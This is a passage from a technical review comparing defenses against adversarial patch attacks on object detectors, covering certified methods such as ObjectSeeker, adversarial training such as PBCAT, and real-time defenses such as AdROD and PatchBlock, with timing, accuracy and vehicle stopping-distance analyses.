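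On COCO, YOLOv4 took 55.2 ms per image, BagNet 65.2 ms and the comparison 0.3 ms, for a total of 120.7 ms, or 2.2 times the undefended time. Running the two networks in parallel on two GPUs would take 65.5 ms. BagNet takes the same time whichever detector it checks, so the relative overhead is larger for faster detectors. With both networks on one GPU, a detector that needed 15 ms alone would take more than five times as long.

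### ObjectSeeker cuts the image

ObjectSeeker needs no special classifier. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image, and each line divides the image into two parts. ObjectSeeker then works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the whole image and keep its boxes as "base boxes".
2. For each line, black out one part and run the detector on the other, then do the reverse. Collect all the resulting "masked boxes".
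3. Discard a masked box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a base box of the same class.
4. Group the remaining masked boxes that largely overlap, and replace each group with one box that covers them all.
5. Output the base boxes and the merged boxes.

On a clean image, base boxes cover nearly all the masked boxes, so ObjectSeeker discards those and the output barely changes. If a patch on the right of the picture makes the detector miss a pedestrian on the left, ObjectSeeker can split the image along a vertical line between them, blacking out the whole patch and leaving the pedestrian intact. The detector then finds the pedestrian, and ObjectSeeker keeps the detection because no base box covers it. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, every part of the image without the patch shows only some of the body, such as the head or the legs, and the detector has to recognize a person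 from that.

An attacker who knows the defense could use the patch to create a false base box that removes the good masked box in step 3. The 60% rule limits the damage. If the masked box b satisfies

(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside the object) / area of the object > T,

then any base box that removes b must itself cover more than a share T of the object. For example, if b lies entirely inside the object and covers half of it, the false box has to cover more than 30% of the object. The object therefore stays in the output, though perhaps with a badly fitting box.

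Double masking, as in PatchCleanser, requires the operator to choose a maximum patch size in advance. ObjectSeeker uses the same lines for every patch size and shape, and only the certification test requires the patch size.

### Counting the detector runs

With k lines in each direction, there are 2k lines and 4k masked images. The default of k = 30 gives 120 masked images and one whole image, or 121 runs. At YOLO-small's 14.9 ms per run on the Jetson, that would take 1.8 seconds.

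Several patches require one mask each, applied at the same time. Many combinations are duplicates, because blacking out two strips from the left edge is the same as blacking out only the wider one. The visible part is always a rectangle, so the number of runs is the number of different rectangles the masks can leave.

| Patches | Detector runs with 30 lines in each direction | Time at 14.9 ms per run |
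|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 1.8 seconds |
| 2 | 4,591 | 68 seconds |
| 3 | 56,791 | 14 minutes |
| 4 or more | 246,016 | 61 minutes |

Zheng and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, and the number of mask combinations does grow exponentially. The number of different images stops growing at four patches because a rectangle has only four sides, but with four patches each frame already takes an hour to process.

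Xiang and colleagues tried the two-patch version on 200 VOC images with only ten lines in each direction, which requires 531 different runs. Clean AP stayed at 94.4%. Certified recall against two patches of 0.5% each was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they were on it. The test covered only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so the true values may be lower.

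### Clean AP and certified recall

Xiang and colleagues ran both defenses with the same two detectors, YOLOR (a one-stage model) and Swin (a Mask R-CNN built on a vision transformer). The patch is a square covering 1% of the image. It is "on" the object if it overlaps the object's box, "far" if the gap between them exceeds 10% of the image's width and height, and "near" otherwise.

| Test set and detector | Defense | Clean AP without | Clean AP with | Certified, far | Certified, near | Certified, on |
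|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 70.3% | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| COCO, Swin | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 69.2% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| VOC, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 94.3% | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
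| VOC, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| VOC, Swin | DetectorGuard | 93.9% | 92.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |

ObjectSeeker loses at most 0.3 points more clean AP than DetectorGuard and certifies 1.5 to 5 times as many objects, including their classes. Protecting the class accounts for part of the loss in clean AP, because a detector given only half a motorbike may label it a bicycle. A version of ObjectSeeker that ignores classes in step 3 recovers 0.3 to 0.5 points of clean AP and certifies 2.5 to 4.4 points more.

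Adding lines takes more time, but in the tests on VOC it lowered clean AP by less than 0.5 points. Certified recall barely improved beyond 30 lines.

Both defenses do badly when the patch is on the object, as it would be if an attacker wore it printed on a T-shirt. This is partly because no defense can find an object that the patch covers completely, and 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, compared with 9.7% in VOC.

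The figures also depend on the lenient threshold of T = 0. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, ObjectSeeker's certified recall with YOLOR on VOC falls from 58.9% to 34.5% for far patches and from 18.0% to 4.4% for patches on the object. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of objects against far patches at a clean recall of 80%. Certified recall can exceed clean recall because clean recall requires a well-fitting box and the certificate at T = 0 doesn't.

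A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5, which rules out boxes that cover only a sliver of the object or span the whole image. With YOLOR on COCO, it certified 37.8% of objects at 69.2% clean AP, but only against patches far from the object.

### Later measurements of ObjectSeeker

In 2026, Wu and colleagues confirmed that the accuracy loss is small. With YOLO-small on COCO, ObjectSeeker lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 56.2% to 55.7%. Recall rose from 51.5% to 52.0% and precision fell from 66.6% to 66.2%, as expected from a defense that only adds boxes.

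The defense took 96.6 times as long as the undefended detector, the highest overhead in the comparison. On the Jetson, this would be about 1.4 seconds per frame. The overhead is lower than expected from 121 runs, perhaps because the GPU processed some of the masked images together.

With ten lines in each direction, Xiang and colleagues cut the time per VOC image from 770.6 ms on one RTX A4000 to 117.4 ms on eight. Shrinking the images from 1,280 to 640 pixels cut the time to 39.6 ms, or 25 frames per second, and lowered certified recall against far patches only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%. Even at 640 pixels, a single camera needs eight workstation GPUs to reach that speed. DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the compute budget is below about 20 times that of the undefended detector.

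Wu and colleagues also attacked ObjectSeeker with patches on or beside four kinds of object. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of object, averaged over the patches. It also includes AdROD-I, their own continuous defense, which takes 13.1 times as long as the undefended detector.

| Object | Patch designs | No defense | ObjectSeeker | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4 | 66.4% | 57.5% | 18.7% |
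| Person | 2 | 63.6% | 43.0% | 13.0% |
| Traffic light | 2 | 58.6% | 40.1% | 14.9% |
| Car | 2 | 89.1% | 89.3% | 26.8% |

ObjectSeeker helps somewhat with people and traffic lights but not with cars. These results don't contradict its guarantee, because most of the patches overlap the object, where ObjectSeeker certifies least. This attack success rate also counts a badly fitting box as a success for the attacker, while the certificate allows such boxes.

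### A proved bound and a measured score

Zheng and colleagues compared the two certified defenses with the empirical ones under the T-SEA attack. The scores are AP for people.

| Defense | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
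| NAPGuard | 87.4% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 83.6% |

With one patch on YOLOv3, NAPGuard and NutNet, which find the patch and cover it, score about 18 points higher than the certified defenses. DetectorGuard's scores are hard to interpret because it can only raise an alert, not restore a missing box. Its gain of 36 points must therefore depend on how the benchmark scores alerts.

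A second patch barely lowers ObjectSeeker's score here. However, *DisPatch* (2025), which introduces a diffusion-based defense, reports that ObjectSeeker degrades significantly on INRIA-Person because most attacked images contain several patches. The number and placement of patches may explain the difference.

The scores show how each defense handled particular patches, whereas a certificate covers every patch of the stated size. For the same images, patch size and definition of a detection, a defense's recall under the worst possible patch is at least the share of objects it certifies and at most the lowest recall measured. ObjectSeeker with YOLOR is guaranteed to detect at least part of each of 15.5% of the objects in COCO, wherever the patch is. NAPGuard and NutNet have no such guarantee. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing empirical defenses,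 though some defenses resisted better than others.

The floor may also be far below the level to which an attacker can actually reduce the detector's performance. Certification uses the worst patch position for each object separately, while a real patch has only one position at a time. Certification also allows pixel values that a printer can't reproduce. An object without a certificate may therefore still be safe in practice.

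### Certified detectors in 2025 and 2026

ObjectSeeker still appears to be the strongest certified patch defense for detectors. It was the newest certified method in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark and the only one in Wu and colleagues' 2026 comparison. The newer patch certificates, such as HiCert and MRCert, are for classifiers.

Formal verification, which computes what a network can output for a whole range of inputs, has so far handled only very small detectors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a test with a reduced YOLOv2 that takes 52×52 images, which have less than a hundredth of the pixels in a 640×640 frame. The verification programs have to prove that the detector still produces at least one box that locates the object after any limited change to the image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks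 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again uses a YOLOv2 with a much smaller network inside.

*LipSSD* (2026), which makes detectors less sensitive to small changes in the input, describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models. It also discusses median smoothing, which certifies both the position and the class of a box. This guarantee covers more than ObjectSeeker's, but it holds only if the total change to the image stays below a fixed limit, which a patch that turns black pixels white can easily exceed.

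## Can the cost be paid during training instead?

Adversarial training, which puts patches into the training images, changes neither the model's layers nor its number of weights, so each frame still takes only one forward pass. However, it makes training longer and lowers clean accuracy. Both effects are small when the model trains on a few ready-made patches, but this leaves it open to other attacks. Broader training protects against more attacks but probably lowers clean accuracy much more.

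### Two nested loops

An inner loop makes patches that fool the current model, and an outer loop adjusts the model's weights to give the right answer on the patched images. In the notation used above for making a patch, with w for the weights and L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), the goal is

min over w of E[ max over p, l of L(f_w(A(p, x, l)), y) + L(f_w(x), y) ].

The last term keeps clean images in training. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained small classifiers this way on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, leaving half of each batch clean. Their inner loop optimizes an 8×8 patch over 25 steps. Each step computes how the loss depends on every pixel of the patch, then changes each pixel slightly to raise the loss. It can also move the patch by two pixels if that raises the loss further.

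Clean accuracy did not fall. The error rate on clean images dropped from 9.7% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 2.7% on traffic signs. Under the strongest attack, error fell from 100% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.8% to 10.6% on the signs. But Rao and colleagues kept the patches out of the central 10×10 pixels of each 32×32 image, where a sign's symbol usually is, and report that accuracy dropped significantly without this restriction.

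The protection also depends on how many steps the attack runs. A CIFAR-10 model trained with randomly placed patches had an error of 16.7% against a 25-step attack and 57.2% against a 1,000-step attack.

### Why the training bill multiplies

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each step of the inner loop adds one of each, so an attack with N steps raises the number of passes in each direction from 1 to N + 1. In Rao and colleagues' set-up, a patched image needs 26 passes in each direction and a clean one needs 1, an average of 13.5 times the normal work. Testing four new patch positions at every step adds four forward passes per step.

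None of this work remains after training, because the operator deploys only the final weights. (Mask-aware training, which Saxena and colleagues use for certificates, doesn't bring this saving, since PatchCleanser still has to classify every masked copy.)

In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues describe a method that avoids most of the extra passes. A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradients for the weights. Continuing to the input gives the gradients for the pixels with almost no extra computation. The method therefore uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. It repeats this m times on the same batch so that the attack can develop, and divides the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m. Shafahi and colleagues report that this is 7 to 30 times faster than other strong adversarial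 training methods.

"Free" adversarial training adds little computation to each update, but the full run still takes longer than ordinary training. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), the method took two days to train a robust ImageNet classifier, while ordinary training takes hours.

The method saves computation but still lowers clean accuracy. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) applied it to Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, with faint changes to the whole image rather than patches. Clean AP was 80.4% with normal training, 75.7% with two repeats per batch, 69.7% with four and 64.7% with six. AP under attack was highest with four repeats, at 32.2%. A full ten-step inner loop gave nearly the same results as four repeats, 68.9% clean and 32.4% under attack, but took about ten times as long.

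### PBCAT

The inner loop takes more compute for detectors because an image can contain many objects, each with its own patch. The appendix to *PBCAT* (2025) estimates that Rao and colleagues' method would need n × k × (1 + t) passes per update for n objects, k steps and t candidate positions. With seven objects, 25 steps and four positions, that is 875 passes. Optimising all the patches in an image together would avoid some of these passes.

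PBCAT, short for Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training, needs one forward and one backward pass however many objects there are. Li, Zhu and colleagues build each training image as follows:

1. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random place near the centre of its box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to use the patch as a clue to where the box ends.
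2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the half where the gradient is largest, since changes there affect the loss most. For a square object, the full patch covers 16% of the box and the kept part 8%.
3. Add faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. The patch may change pixels by up to 64/255.
4. Run one forward and one backward pass, then use the gradients to update the weights, the patch and the noise.

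The noise is there because clothing printed with an adversarial pattern can cover most of a person. Doubling the width of the training patches worsened the defense against one such pattern, lowering AP from 50.8% to 24.6%, perhaps because the larger patches hid too much of the object.

The next table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for a whole outfit, and AdvCaT resembles camouflage. The attacker optimised every patch and pattern with knowledge of the defense. "Image-wide training" is Li, Chen and Hu's method, which trains with faint noise and no patches.

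| Defense | Clean INRIA-Person | Patch from Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Image-wide training | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowers clean AP on INRIA-Person by 0.8 points and gives far more protection than the locators, which fail almost completely against clothing. Training with square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% against the patch, slightly below the undefended detector, and 1.6% against AdvTexture. Adding the noise raised these figures to 72.8% and 24.9%, and choosing the squares by gradient accounts for the rest of PBCAT's gain.

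### The clean cost on COCO

Li, Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as slight, but they report no clean AP on COCO. PBCAT builds on image-wide training, which lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP on COCO from 62.2% to 49.3%, a drop of 12.9 points, in Li, Chen and Hu's tests. On INRIA-Person, the drop from image-wide training is only 0.3 points (see the table above). PBCAT's small loss on INRIA-Person is therefore a poor guide to its loss on all 80 COCO classes, which may also exceed ten points.

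Averaged over the stricter COCO thresholds, AP fell most for small objects, dropping by 38%, from 24.3% to 15.0%, compared with 23% for large ones. A vehicle using this detector would miss more pedestrians and signs in the distance, even when no adversarial patch is present.

| | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean COCO AP, normal training | 62.2% | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| Clean COCO AP, image-wide training | 49.3% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
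| PBCAT, AP under AdvTexture | 60.2% | 55.1% | 16.8% |
| PBCAT, AP under AdvCaT | 56.4% | 26.0% | 56.8% |
| Training time, image-wide | 34 hours | 26 hours | 32 hours |
| Training time, PBCAT | 44 hours | 38 hours | 48 hours |

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT takes 44 hours on eight RTX 3090 GPUs, or 352 GPU-hours. PBCAT takes longer than image-wide training mostly because the code that chooses patch locations runs on the CPU. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe the compute required as comparable to that of standard training. That is true of each update, but they train for 48 epochs, four times the basic 12-epoch schedule for such detectors.

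PBCAT also starts from a backbone (the part of the detector that extracts features) already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Li, Chen and Hu estimate that this pre-training takes three or four times as long as normal pre-training. Anyone can download such a backbone for ResNet-50, but none was available for the custom networks in current YOLO models, so Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test YOLO. This is a serious gap, since YOLO models are a common choice for real-time cameras.

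### Training YOLO-small on one kind of object

Wu and colleagues trained two versions of YOLO-small, one with adversarial patches on people and one with patches on stop signs. Both reached 53.9% mAP on clean COCO images, 2.3 points below the undefended model's 56.2%, with no added latency. In the same test, SAC lost less accuracy and JPEG compression lost slightly more, but both were far slower.

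The protection was narrow. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the patch designs for each kind of object.

| Attacked object | No defense | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 37.5–85.1% | 9.3–19.0% |
| Traffic light | 44.3–72.9% | 23.4–48.3% |
| Car | 86.8–91.3% | 50.4–61.4% |
| Person | 58.7–68.5% | 64.6–67.6% |

The training helped somewhat with traffic lights and cars but not with people. One patch design succeeded slightly more often against people after the training, 64.6% of the time instead of 58.7%. In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the version trained on stop signs did about as well as AdROD, Wu and colleagues' own defense, which they train only on clean images. The version trained on people did much worse.

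Even the stop-sign results may overstate the trained detector's robustness, because Wu and colleagues made these patches against the undefended detector. An attacker with access to the trained detector could make new patches for it.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), Bayer, Becker and colleagues tested five rounds of adversarial training on YOLOv10. In each round, they made patches against the latest detector and then retrained it for 100 epochs on COCO, with a 25% chance of a patch on each person. Clean AP for people stayed between 58% and 59%. But new patches still worked against the retrained detectors, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

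A detector retrained only on the newest patches did worse than its predecessor against the previous round's patches. Keeping all the old patches in the training set fixed this.

### Does broader training transfer better?

Wu and colleagues' versions of adversarial training may have failed on other objects because the training was so narrow. PBCAT's results support this explanation. PBCAT trains on all 80 COCO classes, so the test contains no new classes, and it withstands clothing patterns that look nothing like its training patches. Against T-SEA patches made for the undefended Faster R-CNN, it raised AP from 31.7% to 90.9%.

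Other tests had similar results. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a pattern reduced the undefended detector and every defense except adversarial training to less than 5.32% AP. An adversarially trained detector kept 62.65% AP against a pattern made for the undefended detector. Zhang and colleagues filmed people in printed adversarial clothing and found that adversarial training alone gave very high AP, though this clothing was also designed to fool an undefended detector.

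The reply is convincing about protection, though transfer varies between detectors: PBCAT reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture with DN-DETR. It is less convincing about clean accuracy. The faint noise does much to extend PBCAT's protection to clothing, but training with such noise also lowered clean COCO AP by about 13 points. Wu and colleagues' narrow patch training lost 2.3 points, and Bayer and colleagues' lost about one. The comparison is rough because the detectors and measures differ, but it suggests that an operator can't expect PBCAT's breadth of protection with a loss as small as YOLO-small's. Measuring PBCAT's clean COCO AP with and without the noise would settle much of the question.

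### Retraining many deployed models

Training compute depends on the number of different models, not the number of cameras, because cameras with the same model can share weights. Suppose an operator has ten detectors for different cameras and chips and updates each one four times a year. At PBCAT's 44 hours per run, a server with eight GPUs would be busy for 1,760 hours, or about 73 days, a year.

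This still takes little compute compared with a defense that runs on every frame. A locator that adds 5 ms per frame at 30 frames per second occupies a processor 15% of the time. Across 1,000 cameras, that equals 150 processors running constantly. In 2.4 hours, they use as many processor-hours as an entire PBCAT run. The processors in cameras and training servers differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion for a large fleet.

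Responding to new attacks takes additional compute. Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on an RTX 4090 to make one patch, so a round with three new patches would take about 10.5 hours before retraining starts. The operator may have to repeat this for each detector, since a patch made for one may be a weak training example for another.

Retesting the detector may take more work than retraining it. Retraining changes the detector's behaviour on ordinary images, so the operator has to repeat the accuracy tests on clean images for every class and camera type before installing the new weights. Ten models with four updates a year would need 40 rounds of testing, although regular updates would require many of them anyway. An operator who buys detectors without the training code and data can't retrain them, and would have to ask the supplier to do it or put a separate defense in front of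 the detector.

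## Can a vehicle or surveillance camera run a defense in real time?

Adversarial training doesn't change the processing time per frame, but most other defenses increase it. A vehicle needs each result quickly enough to react before the scene changes too much. A surveillance system can usually wait longer, but a single device often handles video from many cameras.

### How much time does a vehicle have?

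A common deadline for an autonomous vehicle to process a scene is 100 ms. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, based it on human reaction times. Drivers take about 600 ms to react to an interruption they expect and 850 ms to one they don't, and the fastest possible human action takes 100 to 150 ms. To be safer than a person, the vehicle should therefore finish within 100 ms and process the scene at least ten times a second. This is a design target, and they describe the true requirement as largely undefined.

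The 100 ms target covers the whole chain from camera image to driving decision, including tracking, localization and route planning, so the detector gets only part of it. The target also applies to slow frames, so Lin, Zhang and colleagues recommend judging a system by its 99.99th-percentile latency, or even its worst case, instead of its average.

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a public speed test for vehicle computers with similar demands. The test sends a camera-based detector 15 images a second, which leaves 67 ms to process each one before the next arrives. A 3D detector receives 12 sets a second, each containing six images. The score is the 99.9th-percentile latency, and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* specifies 100,000 queries for each constant-rate test, which takes almost two hours at 15 a second. The single-camera images measure 3840×2160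 pixels, so each has about 20 times as many pixels as the 640×640 frames on which Wu and colleagues timed defenses.

Vehicle cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 frames per second, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). A detector can skip some frames, but the effect on driving depends on the rest of the vehicle. In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), a simulated vehicle's driving score rose by 20% when its model ran at 20 frames per second instead of 1. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested a controller that keeps adjusting steering and speed between perception results, and its driving score hardly changed at lower perception rates. When the same network instead held each command until the next result, driving performance collapsed at five results per second.

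### How AdROD works

Wu and colleagues designed AdROD for embedded computers in vehicles. It creates new versions of the detector for every frame, so an attacker can't optimise a patch against the exact network that will process the image.

A HyperNetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, turns random noise into these new versions. Generating all the weights of YOLO-small would take a HyperNetwork with 635 million parameters. AdROD generates only a small change to each layer's existing weights Θ,

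Θ′ = Θ + BA,

where B is a tall matrix with four columns and A is a wide one with four rows. For a layer with 512×512 weights, A and B together contain 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. This reduces the HyperNetwork to about 10 million parameters.

In its continuous mode, AdROD processes each frame in four steps:

1. Generate ten detectors from ten random noise vectors.
2. Make a shuffled copy of the image for each detector by rearranging the pixels within every 4×4 block. The same noise vector sets the order, and each detector has learned to read images shuffled in its own way.
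3. Run the ten detectors and measure how much their objectness scores disagree for each candidate box. Keep boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keep less confident ones only if they are among the ten with the most disagreement.
4. Run the original detector on the unshuffled image and merge the results. If two boxes largely overlap and have the same class, keep the original detector's box, which usually fits better.

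The third step relies on the ten detectors' scores varying more for hidden objects than for ordinary false detections. A patch rarely fools all ten equally, so their scores for a hidden stop sign vary widely. When one detector mistakes a bush for a person, the others tend to give that detection similarly low scores.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately with the SysAdv patch on stop signs and measured clean mAP on COCO at an IoU of 0.5.

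| Version | Attack success rate | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO-small | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Shuffled images, no retraining | 83.4% | 13.2% |
| Generated weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Shuffling only, with training | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both, keeping every box | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Both, with steps 3 and 4 (continuous mode) | 19.5% | 54.1% |

Combining generated weights with shuffling works much better than using either alone, but keeping every box from every detector lowers clean mAP by 13.8 points. Selecting boxes by disagreement and merging them with the original results recovers 11.7 of those points without weakening the protection.

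### Starting the ensemble only when an object vanishes

AdROD's on-demand mode normally runs only the original detector and a Kalman filter, a simple method for predicting where each tracked object will be in the next frame. An object that drives away shrinks in the image before it disappears, and one that passes behind something usually disappears gradually, but a patch can make an object vanish at full size.

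When a tracked object suddenly disappears, AdROD puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the detector finds it again within three frames, AdROD treats the gap as an ordinary lapse. Otherwise, it starts the generated detectors one at a time and stops once they have found every object on the list. If they keep failing, AdROD issues a warning and switches them off.

The length of the wait affects both protection and running time. In an outdoor test, the attack success rate was 3.3% with a one-frame wait, 5.8% with three frames and 7.9% with five. But with a one-frame wait, the extra detectors started at almost every momentary lapse.

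The table gives the results on the Jetson AGX Xavier.

| Mode | Relative time | Frames per second | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.00 | 66.9 | 56.2% |
| Continuous | 13.11 | 5.4 | 54.1% |
| On demand, idle | 1.03 | 68.7 | not measured |
| On demand, under attack | 5.08 on average | 13.9 | not measured |

Wu and colleagues could not measure the on-demand mode's clean mAP on COCO because tracking needs video. The mode probably loses very little accuracy, since it returns the original detector's boxes until something vanishes. They don't report how often ordinary traffic starts the extra detectors, so the average running time on a normal drive is uncertain.

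The on-demand mode takes 72 ms per frame under attack (13.9 frames per second), and Wu and colleagues conclude that it meets the 100 ms deadline. Their conclusion is too generous, because the deadline covers the whole driving system and applies to slow frames as well as average ones. The relative time with k generated detectors is 1.21k + 1.03, which reaches 13.13, or about 196 ms, if all ten detectors run. Running at most four would keep detection under 88 ms but give up some protection.

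NVIDIA reports that its newer Jetson AGX Orin runs production models 3.3 times as fast as the AGX Xavier. If AdROD sped up by the same factor, its continuous mode would take about 56 ms per frame (18 frames per second). But processing images at the resolution in Shojaei and colleagues' benchmark would add more time than the newer hardware saves.

### Road tests

Wu and colleagues printed a SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m away. The patch had no effect beyond 12 m. It hid the sign from the undefended detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in all frames between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% of the closest frames. With the defense running, the attack success rate averaged over the approach was 2.5% in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode.

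Results were weaker in a third-party vehicle security challenge. The vehicle drove at 20 km/h and recorded ten frames per second, and its wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. Wu and colleagues made a low-resolution patch and a high-resolution one.

| Patch | Undefended | Continuous | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| High resolution | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

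AdROD prevented more than half of the failures, but the detector still missed or misread the sign in roughly a quarter to a third of frames. A vehicle may stop anyway, because it doesn't need to detect the sign in every frame. The test used recordings that the organisers released afterwards, so it measured detection but not live operation in the vehicle.

AdROD also works with Faster R-CNN. Four generated detectors reduced the outdoor attack success rate from 63.5% to 9.0% in continuous mode and 7.1% on demand. Clean mAP fell from 25.2% to 22.2% in continuous mode, a larger loss than with YOLO-small.

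### Simulated stops

Wu and colleagues then tested whether a simulated car would stop at a sign with a SysAdv patch. The car starts to brake once it detects the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. When the sign had no patch, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without AdROD.

With the patch, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed increased. With either AdROD mode, the car made every stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still made every stop in continuous mode but occasionally missed one in on-demand mode, because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track and detect its disappearance.

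These runs updated perception 20 times a second, far more often than the continuous mode can on the Xavier, so Wu and colleagues repeated them at lower rates. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode still missed no stops, while the on-demand mode missed more at five to ten updates a second. In their outdoor example, the extra detectors started two frames after the sign first vanished. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 m in two frames at 20 updates a second, and 4.4 m at five.

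The on-demand mode needs the detector to find an object at least once before the patch takes effect. If a patched sign first comes into view at close range, for example around a corner, AdROD may never start tracking it and so can't detect its disappearance. Wu and colleagues suggest running the full set of detectors periodically as a fallback. Neither mode is designed to catch fake objects, such as a projected stop sign. Patches optimised against AdROD did only slightly better than ordinary ones in the stop-sign tests.

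### How far does the vehicle travel while it waits?

At 40 km/h, a vehicle covers 11.1 m every second. The distance it travels while processing one frame is therefore

distance = 11.1 m/s × relative time × 0.015 s.

The table applies this to the defenses that Wu and colleagues timed.

| Defense | Relative time | Time per frame | Distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
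| LGS | 1.1 | 16 ms | 0.2 m |
| AdROD, on demand under attack | 5.08 | 76 ms | 0.8 m |
| SAC | 5.6 | 84 ms | 0.9 m |
| JPEG | 6.7 | 100 ms | 1.1 m |
| AdROD, continuous | 13.11 | 196 ms | 2.2 m |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 1.4 s | 16 m |

The outdoor patch worked mainly between 12 and 4 m from the sign, and a vehicle at 40 km/h crosses those 8 m in 0.72 seconds. The continuous mode can process about four frames in that time, but ObjectSeeker can't finish one. If ObjectSeeker started on a frame taken 12 m from the sign, the vehicle would be 4 m past the sign when the result arrived.

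Hard braking at 7 m/s² stops a vehicle from 40 km/h in 8.8 m. If the continuous mode first recovers the sign in a frame taken 12 m away, the result arrives at 9.8 m, which leaves about a metre to spare. The true delay can be almost twice as long, because a sign that comes into view just after one frame isn't captured until the next. The vehicle could then travel nearly 4.4 m before the result arrives, leaving about 7.6 m, which is too short for a full stop.

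Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 20.6 m, so at this speed a vehicle should have started to brake before it comes within 12 m, where the patch starts to work. A patch with this range is therefore more dangerous at lower speeds or if the vehicle cancels its stop when it no longer detects the sign. The range depends on the camera and the patch size, and a larger patch might work from further away.

### PatchBlock on Jetson boards

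PatchBlock, which Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, presented at the DATE conference, runs on the CPU and leaves the GPU free for the main model. It has three stages:

1. Cut the image into chunks with a sliding window of about 50 pixels.
2. Compute the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours, then use an isolation forest to find the most unusual chunks. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly, and an unusual item ends up alone after only a few splits.
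3. Simplify those chunks with singular value decomposition, which rewrites each one as a sum of patterns. PatchBlock keeps enough of the strongest patterns to retain 85 to 90% of the information.

PatchBlock reduced the time to compute mutual information from about 250 ms to 60 ms on a laptop by comparing chunks only with their neighbours instead of with the whole image. It also chooses splits where the two resulting groups differ most, so the forest needs fewer splits.

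The table gives results for Brown and colleagues' toaster-style patch on ImageNet and Thys and colleagues' patch on INRIA-Person. For YOLOv4, the last accuracy figure is average precision.

| Board | Model | Clean, no defense | Patched, no defense | Patched, PatchBlock | PatchBlock time | Model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 204 ms | 61 ms |
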